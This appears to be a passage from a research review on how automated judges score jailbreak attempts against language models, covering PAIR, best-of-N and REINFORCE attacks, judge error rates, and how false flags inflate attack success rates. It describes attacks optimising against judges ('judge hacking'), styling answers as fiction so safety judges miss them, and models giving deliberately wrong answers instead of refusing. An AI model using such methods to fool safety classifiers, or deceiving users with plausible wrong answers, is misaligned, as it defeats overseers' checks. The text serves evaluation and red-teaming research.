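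The target's responses can also provide too little feedback. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models' highly uniform refusals may explain why another feedback-based attack did badly on them. If every refusal reads the same, the attacker model cannot use the score or the text to identify which attempt came closest. This could also be why PAIR and TAP fell so far behind best-of-N on those models, though nobody has tested it.

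Graded feedback matters most when no language model reads the answers. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, built an attack that uses access to the target's internals to adjust a string of text attached to the request. The adjustments make answers that a judge rates as harmful more probable and those it rates as harmless less probable. The judge's score was nearly always close to 0 or 1, which the researchers say gave "only little guidance". They got around this partly by having the judge score the openings of answers as well as the full text.

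The attack also gets gradual feedback that PAIR lacks. Once it has found one harmful answer, it can measure how probable each new string makes that answer, even if the target isn't yet likely to give it. This feedback is useful even with random changes to the string. When Geisler and colleagues made such changes and used their judge-based measure only to select the best version, the attack still did much better than standard GCG.

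### How the PAIR researchers chose a judge

Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges on 100 answers. Three experts labelled each answer, and the majority label was used. The published percentages fit a sample of 43 harmful and 57 harmless answers, and the counts in the last two columns are calculated from that split.

| Candidate judge | Agreement with people | False positive rate | Harmful answers missed | Correct flags | Wrong flags |
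|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% | 40 | 9 |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% | 30 | 6 |
| List of refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% | 36 | 13 |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 23 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% | 21 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% | 11 | 2 |

Three of the candidate judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but they made different mistakes. The phrase list wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the harmless answers, while Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content, missed almost half of the harmful ones. GPT-4 agreed with people considerably more often than any other candidate.

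The researchers nevertheless chose Llama Guard. They argued that it is more important to avoid calling harmless behaviour a jailbreak than to catch every success, even if this lowers the measured success rate of all attacks. Llama Guard's weights are also public, so others can reproduce the results. The researchers mistakenly describe its false positive rate as the lowest. BERT, a small older language model, had a lower rate, and GPT-4 Turbo tied with Llama Guard.

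The choice is still defensible, because BERT missed three quarters of the harmful answers and Llama Guard had the highest ratio of correct to wrong flags. But these comparisons depend on only a few answers. Llama Guard made four wrong flags and BERT made two. With four errors in 57, Llama Guard's true rate of wrong flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

Llama Guard's conservative labeling also makes the search less efficient, since PAIR will keep searching after about half of its successes. The experts only labeled responses as jailbreaks or not, so the comparison couldn't determine which judge was best at ranking near misses.

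### Optimising against the judge

When an attack adjusts its inputs to raise a judge's score, it can succeed by making answers more harmful or by making the judge wrong more often. For a judge that says yes or no, the average score of an input's answers is

$$\text{average score} = p\,r + (1-p)\,f$$

where p is the share of the answers that are harmful, r is the judge's recall and f is its false positive rate on the harmless ones. Suppose that p and f are both 1% and that the judge catches every harmful answer. The average score is then about 2%. A change that triples the share of harmful answers raises it to 4%. A change that makes one harmless answer in ten look harmful raises it to 11%. An optimiser that sees only the score will choose the second change, although it has made nothing more harmful.

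An optimised attack can move towards a judge's mistakes, whereas best-of-N makes random alterations and finds them only by chance. Researchers call exploiting such mistakes reward hacking, or judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge. A false positive rate measured beforehand on a fixed set of answers may therefore be far too low for an optimised attack.

The REINFORCE attack is the clearest case because it maximises the judge's score. On Llama 3 8B, it raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73%, but the same HarmBench judge guided the attack and scored the results. Geisler and colleagues also applied their method to a different base attack, using a smaller HarmBench judge to guide it and the original judge to score the results. Success on the same model rose from 57% to 69%. The method can therefore produce gains that a second judge confirms, though two judges from the same benchmark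 may well make the same mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that a judge's flaws carry over into the attack, but they saw no systematic problem in a random sample of answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) reports a study in which people labeled thousands of answers that an automated judge had flagged. It classes REINFORCE as "explicit judge hacking" and places PAIR among the attacks that "operate independently of judge feedback". But a few lines earlier, the paper describes PAIR as refining its inputs using feedback from the target and a safety judge. The label also conflicts with the published algorithm, which returns the judge's score to the attacker model after every failed attempt and stops when the judge rates an attempt as successful. The label may fit the way the study ran PAIR, but it doesn't fit PAIR in general.

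The judge's score pushes PAIR towards the judge's errors much less than it does REINFORCE. PAIR doesn't calculate which change would raise the score, and a yes-or-no judge gives the attacker model no information except that the attempt failed. But PAIR can still stop on a false positive at any of its 90 attempts, so it isn't a clean example of an attack without judge influence.

The direct evidence of judge hacking is mixed. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a separate judge was somewhat able to tell harmful from harmless answers to ordinary GCG (0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), but not answers to the REINFORCE version (0.48). This would be expected if the optimisation had found answers that merely look harmful. But when they followed several attacks from early to late in the optimisation, people's harmfulness ratings stayed roughly flat. They interpret this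 as a sign that the attacks may be optimising for noise in the judge. However, people rated only answers that a judge had already flagged, and those ratings should have fallen if the attacks had been producing more false positives among them. The flat ratings also can't show whether the attacks were getting more answers flagged.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) used human labels to correct the success rates of an attack optimised on a judge's score. The corrected rates were lower, but the optimised attack still clearly beat the version without optimisation. In that case at least, the improvement was real, although the flawed judge had inflated it.

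Judges' errors are becoming more important because researchers now train attacker models on judges' scores, so the errors can shape every attack the model later writes. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker rewarded by a language model that grades with automatically written scoring guides. In one version, the model under attack is also the grader. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) calls reward hacking a fundamental challenge for such training. It therefore scores the final attacks with a different judge, and it reports substantial agreement between the automated scores and human ratings.

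*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) more strictly separates steering the search from scoring the results. A fast judge steers and stops the search, but its verdicts count in the results only after a panel of models from different companies confirms them. An earlier panel had only three members, and one of them confirmed 99 to 100% of what the fast judge had flagged, so its vote provided almost no check.

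## How do automated judges decide, and how often do they agree with people?

An automated judge can disagree with a person because it misreads an answer or because it defines success differently. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require the answer to be relevant, useful or complete. Two judges can therefore give opposite verdicts on the same answer without either misreading it.

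Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about baking. Someone gets around the training, asks how to make a sponge cake, and receives this answer: "Happy to help! Beat some eggs with sugar until pale, fold in flour and bake until done." The model hasn't refused, but the answer gives no quantities, oven temperature or baking time.

### How each kind of judge reaches a verdict

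The simplest judge uses a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and accepts any response that contains none of them. It would accept the cake answer, but also a page of nonsense or a lecture on oven safety. It would reject a perfect recipe that opened with an apology.

A trained classifier is a language model with extra training on labelled answers. HarmBench's classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, receives the answer and a description of the harmful task, and outputs yes or no. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the task as a success, so its classifier would probably accept the cake answer. Moderation filters are also trained classifiers, but they detect harmful content in general and don't check whether an answer fulfils a particular request.

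Other judges are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. JailbreakBench, a benchmark from 2024, has such a model read the request and the answer and give one overall verdict. The model weighs everything at once, so it could accept or reject the cake answer. JailbreakRadar, a benchmark from 2025, gives the model three criteria: the answer must add something of substance, provide some of the requested information or express willingness to do so, and stay relevant to the request. Incomplete content can meet all three, so JailbreakRadar would accept the cake answer.

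A rubric replaces the overall verdict with separate ratings. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed one to measure whether a model is both willing and able to help. The judge model first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

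A refusal sets "refused" to 1 and the score to 0. Otherwise, the program rescales the two ratings from 1–5 to 0–1 and averages them. If the cake answer gets 2 for specific and 4 for convincing, these become 0.25 and 0.75, and the score is 0.5. The threshold determines whether that counts as a success.

JADES, a judge from 2025, splits the request into weighted sub-questions. It finds the sentences in the answer that are relevant to each one, scores them on a five-level scale and adds up the weighted scores. For the cake, the sub-questions might be which ingredients to use, how much of each, how to mix them and how to bake the batter. If all four count equally and the answer gets full marks for the choice of ingredients and the mixing but nothing for the other two, it scores 0.5. JADES calls anything from 0.25 to 0.75 a partial success.

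Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, observe that jailbreaks often fill answers with irrelevant material, such as a story or a role the model is playing, which can distract a judge. Their judge cuts the answer into chunks and keeps those relevant to the original request as evidence. Two more model calls rate this evidence for relevance and conciseness, and the extraction repeats until the combined rating stops improving. The final verdict uses only the extracted evidence and requires a complete answer, so JailMeter would reject the cake answer.

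In the newest design, from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), a language model reads only the answer and reconstructs the request it would satisfy. Another model call writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different, such as how to decorate a sponge cake. The judge then compares the reconstruction with each decoy in turn and picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither. If the reconstruction wins most of these comparisons, the answer counts as a success. The cake answer might pass, but eggs, sugar and flour are used in many recipes. If the model reconstructed a request for pancakes, the judge would miss a partly useful answer.

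### Tests against human labels

Phrase lists have done worst in tests against human ratings. In 2024, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to jailbreak attempts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), and compared their median rating with nine automated scores. A phrase list overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric each overstated it by about 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase list also tended to rank attacks in the opposite order to people. The moderation filter they tested understated harmfulness because it missed most of the harm in answers that people had rated above zero.

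*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two automated judges, a phrase list and GPT-4, against the majority label of three experts. Each judge missed 13.2% of the harmful answers, but the phrase list wrongly flagged 53.2% of the rest as harmful, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4.

More sophisticated judges differ less from one another. Mu tested six of them in September 2026: HarmBench, JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar, StrongREJECT, JADES and JailMeter. HarmBench has its own classifier, and the other five ran on the same judge model, Qwen3.8-27B-Uncensored. Mu chose a version without safety training so that the judge wouldn't refuse to read harmful text.

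JailbreakQR contains 400 answers, including refusals, from four models released in 2024 or earlier. Three people labelled each answer as failed, partly successful or successful. JailMeter-Eva contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with explicit refusals removed, and people labelled 73 of them as successes. Mu counted partial successes in JailbreakQR as successes, but JailMeter-Eva's labels require a complete answer. The cake answer would therefore be a success in JailbreakQR and a failure in JailMeter-Eva.

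JADES did best on both datasets, agreeing with people on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement, and HarmBench came third. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with people on 85.5% of JailMeter-Eva, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 78% there, and more than a third of JailbreakBench's flags were wrong.

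Mu concludes that breaking the judgment into parts makes judges more accurate. The results fit that explanation, but JADES beat StrongREJECT by only 11 answers out of 400 on one dataset and 7 out of 330 on the other. The makers of JADES and JailMeter also created the datasets, and may have built the same idea of success into both the judge and the labels. This doesn't seem to have decided the ranking, since JADES also won on JailMeter's dataset, where JailMeter ranked behind StrongREJECT.

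*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared trained classifiers with small prompted models on 596 answers, each labeled by three people.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 |

The HarmBench classifier missed fewer than 3% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. The prompted models were usually right when they flagged something, but they missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful answers. The same attack could look very successful when judged by the classifier and completely unsuccessful when judged by Qwen2.5-3B.

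The comparison probably favours the classifier, because the answers come from the set that HarmBench's makers assembled to validate it. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the prompted models, so better wording might have raised their recall. Still, the three models' recall differed by a factor of eleven with the same instructions. Gao also showed that judges can be fooled, so error rates measured on ordinary answers may be too low.

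Davis and colleagues tested the reconstruction game with three judge models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The game almost never misjudged answers that people had labelled as refusals. Most of its errors were missed successes, since the judge model couldn't correctly reconstruct the request from about 40% of the answers that fulfilled it.

Their mathematical analysis shows how much this matters. Let r be the share of answers from which the judge recovers the correct request. Let α be the largest share of successful answers that hide the request, and β the largest share of unsuccessful answers that reveal it. The true share of successful answers, φ, then satisfies

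$$\frac{r-\beta}{1-\beta} \le \varphi \le \frac{r}{1-\alpha}$$

If r is 30%, α is 40% and β is 1%, the true rate is between 29% and 50%. The game therefore gives a fairly trustworthy lower bound, but the true rate could be well above it. Davis and colleagues say nobody should certify a model as safe using the game alone.

### Does the judge model explain the conflicting results?

Huang and colleagues also tested StrongREJECT on JailMeter-Eva, two months before Mu ranked it second on the same 330 answers. In their test, it detected only 25.7% of the successes, while Mu's published scores imply about 89%. Both studies used StrongREJECT's rubric, but Huang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o-mini and Mu ran it on Qwen3.8-27B-Uncensored.

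In a third study, *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) ran StrongREJECT and JADES on Gemini 3 Flash, using 262 answers from JailbreakQR and leaving out partial successes. In the table below, the figures for Mu follow from the accuracy and other summary scores in that study.

| Study | Judge model | Answers | StrongREJECT: recall / precision | JADES: recall / precision |
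|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | JailMeter-Eva | 26% / 69% | not tested |
| Mu | Qwen3.8-27B-Uncensored | JailMeter-Eva | 89% / 81% | 92% / 87% |
| Mu | Qwen3.8-27B-Uncensored | JailbreakQR | 88% / 92% | 91% / 95% |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | JailbreakQR, no partial successes | 100% / 85% | 65% / 91% |

StrongREJECT clearly beat JADES when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge model, which reverses Mu's ranking. JADES missed about 9% of the successes in Mu's test and 35% in Wu and colleagues' test, although leaving out partial successes should have made the remaining ones easier to recognise. The judge model is the most obvious difference between the two tests.

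Davis and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of judge model matters. They had three small models apply the StrongREJECT rubric to the human-labelled answers from the rubric's makers. The average error ranged from 0.24 to 0.39, compared with the 0.08 that Souly and colleagues had reported with GPT-4o-mini. Part of the error arose because two of the three models gave substantial scores to plain refusals, which should have scored zero.

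The paper also measures how the choice of judge model changes the reported success rate. For one attack on a small open model, a judge that gives a single verdict reported 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B and 88% with Gemma 4 12B. The paper attributes this difference to the judge model alone, but each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the answers weren't identical. The answers probably differed much less than the verdicts, because the reconstruction game scored the same two runs at 48% and 42%.

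The judge model can easily cause a gap as large as the one between Huang and colleagues' results and Mu's, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini and found close agreement with people, so that model isn't simply too weak to apply the rubric. The HarmBench classifier provides another check, since it doesn't use a general-purpose judge model. Its precision on JailMeter-Eva was 53% in Huang and colleagues' test, but in Mu's test it clearly outperformed JailbreakBench, whose precision was 65%. A fixed classifier should give nearly the same verdicts on the same answers, so something else about the two set-ups must have differed.

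The threshold is one possible explanation. Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT's scores directly with human ratings, which doesn't require a cut-off between success and failure. Mu reports using the released threshold, while Davis and colleagues say that the original rubric doesn't define one and chose 0.5. Raising the threshold can lower recall or leave it unchanged. Missing scores may also have played a small part. Huang and colleagues' percentages for StrongREJECT fit a total of 314 answers, not 330, which suggests that the judge returned no usable score for 16 answers.

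The name of a judging method therefore isn't enough to identify a judge. StrongREJECT can miss three quarters of successful jailbreaks or none of them, depending on the judge model and the set-up. A published error rate applies only to the combination of method, model and set-up that the researchers tested.

### Do the results for small judges apply to frontier models?

Gao and Davis and colleagues tested small open models, which are cheap to run and give reproducible results. Larger models are generally better judges, though size isn't a reliable guide. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports strong agreement with people for several models of at least 32 billion parameters and for a few smaller ones, such as Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-4o did best. Detailed instructions with examples helped most of the larger models, but most of the smaller ones couldn't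 use them.

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same instructions and the same answers to label as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table shows the share that each judge labelled as compliance in two sets of 900 answers, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Gemma 3 12B.

| Judge | Answers from Qwen2.5-7B | Answers from Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
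| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B never labelled a Gemma answer "compliance", yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% of them, because most were refusals and both judges recognised those. The small judges labelled most of the harmful answers as evasions. Many of the attacks had asked for the harmful content as fiction or history, and the judges' instructions listed fiction as a typical form of evasion. The small judges seem to have reacted to the style of these answers and overlooked their content.

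Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge used each label. This requires no human labels and makes it easy to spot a judge that never uses one of its four labels.

Large prompted judges therefore don't share the very low recall of small ones. But parameter count alone can't explain the difference, because gpt-oss-20b flagged slightly more answers than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Both gpt-oss models reason before they answer, while the small judges gave a one-word verdict straight away. Bin Safi suggests that this may explain the difference, but didn't test it by letting the small judges reason first. The study also didn't test yes-or-no instructions or small models specially trained as judges, so it doesn't show that every small judge fails. Gao's results for the HarmBench classifier are evidence that training can make up for a lack of size.

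The larger judges still differed from one another by a factor of two or more in the table, and it is hard to say which was closest to the truth. Four volunteers labelled a sample of the answers, and after weighting they judged 27% and 28% of the two sets to be compliant. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged only 16.5% and 14.9% on the same samples. This suggests that some large judges also miss many successes, but the effective sample sizes after weighting were only 59 and 33 answers. Gemini's verdicts were also inconsistent, differing for 12% of the Qwen answers when it labelled them three times.

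*MUSE* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between two large judges, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, on 190 answers. They gave the same label to 83.7% of the answers, but GPT-4o counted 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 only 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o was the more lenient. The comparison has no human labels, so it can't show which model was right.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.23 among seven judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges included StrongREJECT, a prompted version of Claude and two versions of Llama Guard. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in definition, because Llama Guard tests for unsafe content and StrongREJECT tests for useful help.

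Frontier judges are thus much less likely to miss nearly every successful jailbreak, but researchers still can't swap one judge for another and expect the same attack success rate.

### Fluent answers that are wrong or useless

Suppose the model had answered the cake question with exact quantities, clear steps and three hours in a very hot oven. The answer would be relevant, specific and complete, but anyone who bakes would notice that the cake would burn. An automated judge or human labeller without expertise in chemistry or computer intrusion can't check answers on those subjects in the same way.

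Jailbroken answers are often poor. An earlier study had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing. To check, they tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would answer harmful requests anyway, and on harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. This helps explain why a phrase list can rank attacks backwards.

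In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. They trained models to refuse questions with known answers in harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology, then jailbroke them and checked their answers. All eight jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. Huang and colleagues object that such subjects may not represent real harmful requests. The loss could well differ for those, but the experiments show that overcoming a refusal doesn't guarantee a competent answer.

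Judges are bad at noticing when a model gives a deliberately wrong answer. Wu and colleagues collected 154 cases in which a model, instead of refusing a harmful request, gave an answer that looked helpful but was deliberately wrong. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge model, StrongREJECT accepted 95.5% of these answers and JADES accepted 79.2%. A judge that gave a single verdict accepted 57.8%, or 57.1% when it could search the web. Nobody checked each answer individually, so some may have been accurate by accident, but this is unlikely to be true of most of them.

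StrongREJECT's result follows from its design, because the rubric rewards convincing answers and a good deception is convincing. The rubric accepted nearly everything that resembled an answer, so its perfect recall with the same judge model in the table above looks less impressive.

Wu and colleagues built a judge, SEAV, that tries to check whether an answer is correct. It divides the answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, identifies which steps depend on others, and checks that they come in a workable order. It then scores whether someone could follow the procedure. They tested the order check on 137 ordinary how-to guides, rearranging the steps so that at least one came too early. Among the guides each judge had first accepted, the verdict changed for 1.5% with StrongREJECT, 15.8% with JADES and 61.0% with SEAV.

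SEAV still accepted 42.2% of the deliberately wrong answers. With another judge model, GLM-5, it accepted 18.2%, so its results also depend heavily on the model behind it. SEAV can also accept instructions that lack the details needed to carry them out. It costs about $200 per thousand answers, so checking 10,000 attempts at a single request would cost about $2,000. This makes SEAV more practical for reviewing flagged answers than for running a search.

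When Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to answers that existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks, it rejected 22% to 51% of them in three datasets and none in JailbreakQR. Nobody has confirmed that these rejections were correct, and whether a rejected answer was mislabelled also depends on what the label is for. If a model complies with a request for weapon instructions but gets them wrong, a developer testing its safety training would still count that as a failure, even though the answer may give an attacker no practical help.

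Existing human labels can't show how accurate judges are on the most technical requests. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that people could check the answers easily. A judge that agrees with people on these requests may still be inaccurate on requests where only an expert would notice the mistake.

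## What happens when a fallible judge checks thousands of attempts?

On any attempt in a best-of-N search, the target model might comply or the judge might make a mistake. Whether a long search produces a real success or a false flag first depends on how rarely the target model complies as well as on the judge's error rates.

### A race between successes and mistakes

Suppose that attempts at a single request are independent and that each gets a harmful answer with probability p. The judge flags a harmful answer with probability r (its recall) and any other answer with probability f (its false positive rate). An attempt then produces a genuine flag with probability pr and a false flag with probability (1 − p)f. If it produces neither, the search continues.

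For the search to end on a genuine flag at attempt n, the first n − 1 attempts must go unflagged and attempt n must produce a genuine flag. For it to end on a false flag at attempt n, the same n − 1 attempts must go unflagged. That first part is equally likely in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison:

$$P(\text{first flag is genuine}) = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

N doesn't appear in the formula. Allowing more attempts makes the search more likely to end in a flag, but it doesn't make that flag more likely to be correct.

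Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The table shows the results when a search can make up to 1,000 attempts at a request.

| Chance of success per attempt | First flag is genuine | Search ends in a flag | Search ends in a genuine flag | Success with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 85% | 40% | 63% |
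| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 66% | 5% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |

The same judge's flags are correct about nine times in ten on the first request but only about one time in twelve on the third. The last row is the most worrying for anyone measuring safety, because the target model never answers the request, yet the search still reports success 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). That is close to the 66% reported for a request the model does occasionally answer, so the reported rate doesn't distinguish a very hard request from an impossible one.

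The formula is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{genuine}}{\text{false}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

The odds that the first flag is genuine depend on the judge only through r/f, the ratio of its true-positive rate to its false-positive rate, which is 900 in this example. The first flag is therefore more likely to be false than genuine when p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is below about one in 900.

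This changes which judge looks best. In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier caught far more of the harmful answers than a prompted Qwen2.5-7B did, but the two judges' precision figures imply that r/f was about three times higher for Qwen. Qwen's flags would be more trustworthy in a long search, as long as it doesn't keep missing the same kind of answer. Qwen flagged few answers, so its precision is uncertain.

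A false positive rate of one in 1,000 is plausible in a search, even though judges compared with human raters mostly had rates of several percent. Those tests contained many borderline answers, while nearly every answer in a search is a plain refusal, which a good judge rarely flags. If 98% of the failed attempts are refusals that the judge always recognises, and it wrongly flags 5% of the rest, its overall false positive rate is one in 1,000. The rate therefore depends on the target model and the attack as well as on the judge. Random alterations that make the target ramble or guess at the request's meaning will raise it.

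### Why the hardest requests collect the most false flags

The share of flags that are genuine doesn't depend on N for a single request, but across a whole test set it falls as N grows. Easy requests get genuine flags early and drop out, while hard ones stay in, and each further attempt on them is another chance for the judge to raise a false flag.

Suppose a test set has 50 requests that succeed once in 100 attempts and 50 that never succeed. With the judge from the table, the expected results are:

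| Attempts allowed per request | Reported ASR | Share of requests with a genuine flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 4% |
| 100 | 36% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 45% |

The reported success rate climbs to 100% even though half the requests are impossible. Nearly all of the increase after the first few hundred attempts comes from the judge's errors. The genuine success rate levels off at 45% instead of 50% because, in about five of the searches that could have succeeded, the judge mistakes a failed attempt for a success and the search ends too early.

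Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, proved and measured this ceiling for computer programs. They had models write many solutions to short programming tasks from two benchmarks, with at least 200 solutions per task on the first benchmark. The judge was each benchmark's original unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the results. The researchers then used the far more thorough tests from later versions of the benchmarks to find out which accepted programs worked. They left out tasks where the original tests rejected correct programs, so the judge's only errors were false positives.

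Their central argument is that no number of attempts lets a weak model catch up with a strong one if the strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted programs are. Several of the models they tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong, as the formula predicts when p is lower and the tests are the same.

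They also found that the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts. This surprised them at first, since each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. The explanation is that most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that 58% of tasks were easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted about a quarter of wrong programs.

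With those values, the chance that a task is easy is 58% before any attempt, 17% after one rejected program and 3% after two, because the model seldom fails an easy task twice. A program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, while one that passes only on the third is right 42% of the time. Even with unlimited attempts, the model gets only 72% of tasks right, compared with 56% for its first attempts.

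False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no reason for the difference. Much of the rise came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The jailbreaking equivalent would be a request on which the judge is unusually easy to fool, and such a request could make every model look vulnerable.

Evidence from mathematics partly supports this. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions that reached the right final answer, and counted those with faulty reasoning as false positives. For the model they tested on three benchmarks, false positives were more common on harder problems. The gap between automatic and human scores persisted as the number of attempts grew, but they don't claim that it widened.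 They also found that false positives most inflate the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts reaches the right answer, which is the same kind of measure as ASR@N.

### What missed successes cost

A missed success does less damage than a false flag, because a later attempt may succeed and get flagged. With no false flags, a judge with recall r reduces the success probability per attempt from p to pr, so the search needs 1/r times as many attempts. At 90% recall, that is 11% more. Llama Guard, which missed almost half of the harmful answers when the PAIR researchers tested it, would roughly double the number of attempts needed. For a request with a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, a search of 10,000 attempts succeeds 63% of the time with a perfect judge and 59% of the time with a judge that misses a tenth of successes at random.

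When the judge also makes false flags, the extra attempts give it more chances to make one. If recall in the earlier example drops from 90% to 45%, the first flag on the one-in-10,000 request is genuine about 4% of the time instead of 8%.

All of this assumes the judge's misses are random. A judge with an average recall of 90% could catch nine in ten successes on every request, or it could catch all of them on 90% of requests and none on the rest. In the second case, more attempts never help with those remaining requests. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility for code and say it is unclear whether it occurs in practice.

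There is some evidence that safety judges' errors depend on the style of the answer. *Know Thy Judge* tested commonly used safety judges and found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers they missed by up to 24 percentage points. Changes designed to fool the judges made some of them miss every harmful answer. If an attack makes the target reply in a style that causes the judge to miss harmful content, such as fiction, the judge will miss it on every attempt and the target will look safer than it is.

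### How the best-of-N researchers handled false flags

Hughes and colleagues knew of this problem and cite Stroebl and colleagues' work as a reason for their precautions. They found a few recurring types among the answers that their GPT-4o judge had wrongly flagged. Some only restated the request. Others were too short to contain anything useful, including most of the wrongly flagged answers in other languages. In a third type, the target model tried to decipher the garbled text instead of answering.

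They added simple rules to keep the search from stopping on these false flags. A flagged answer had to be reasonably long, had to differ from the request by more than a few words, and couldn't contain phrases typical of a model decoding a message. Such rules will occasionally discard a genuine answer, such as a harmful one that is very short. This is worthwhile in a long search, because losing a few percent of recall requires only a few percent more attempts, while removing the most common false flags can raise r/f severalfold.

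The researchers then read every answer that passed the rules and reclassified the remaining false positives as failures, so their published success rates don't have the inflation shown in the tables above. But they didn't restart the searches that false positives had ended, so the rates are too low. The success curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large N. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening to the reclassified answers and warn that it wrongly suggests a limit to the attack.

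The request with a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt shows how large this second error can get. After 10,000 attempts, the unchecked search reports success practically every time. Having a person read the flagged answer afterwards cuts this to 8%, but a search that never stopped on a false flag would succeed about 63% of the time. Human review at the end removes the false successes but can't recover the real ones that the search would have found had it continued. The loss in the 2024 study was presumably much smaller, since the rules caught many false flags before they could stop the search and most successes came early.

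### The audit of 6,642 flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the largest direct check of how much false flags inflate jailbreak results. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. One of the attacks was best-of-N, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. A version of StrongREJECT, trained as a classifier, judged every answer. People then rated flagged answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

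They corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision on that attack. In their main example, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The paper shows the corrected rates only as bars in a chart, without exact figures, so the change in ranking is more certain than any particular rate. Nguyen and colleagues also report that changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of their ranking to the bottom.

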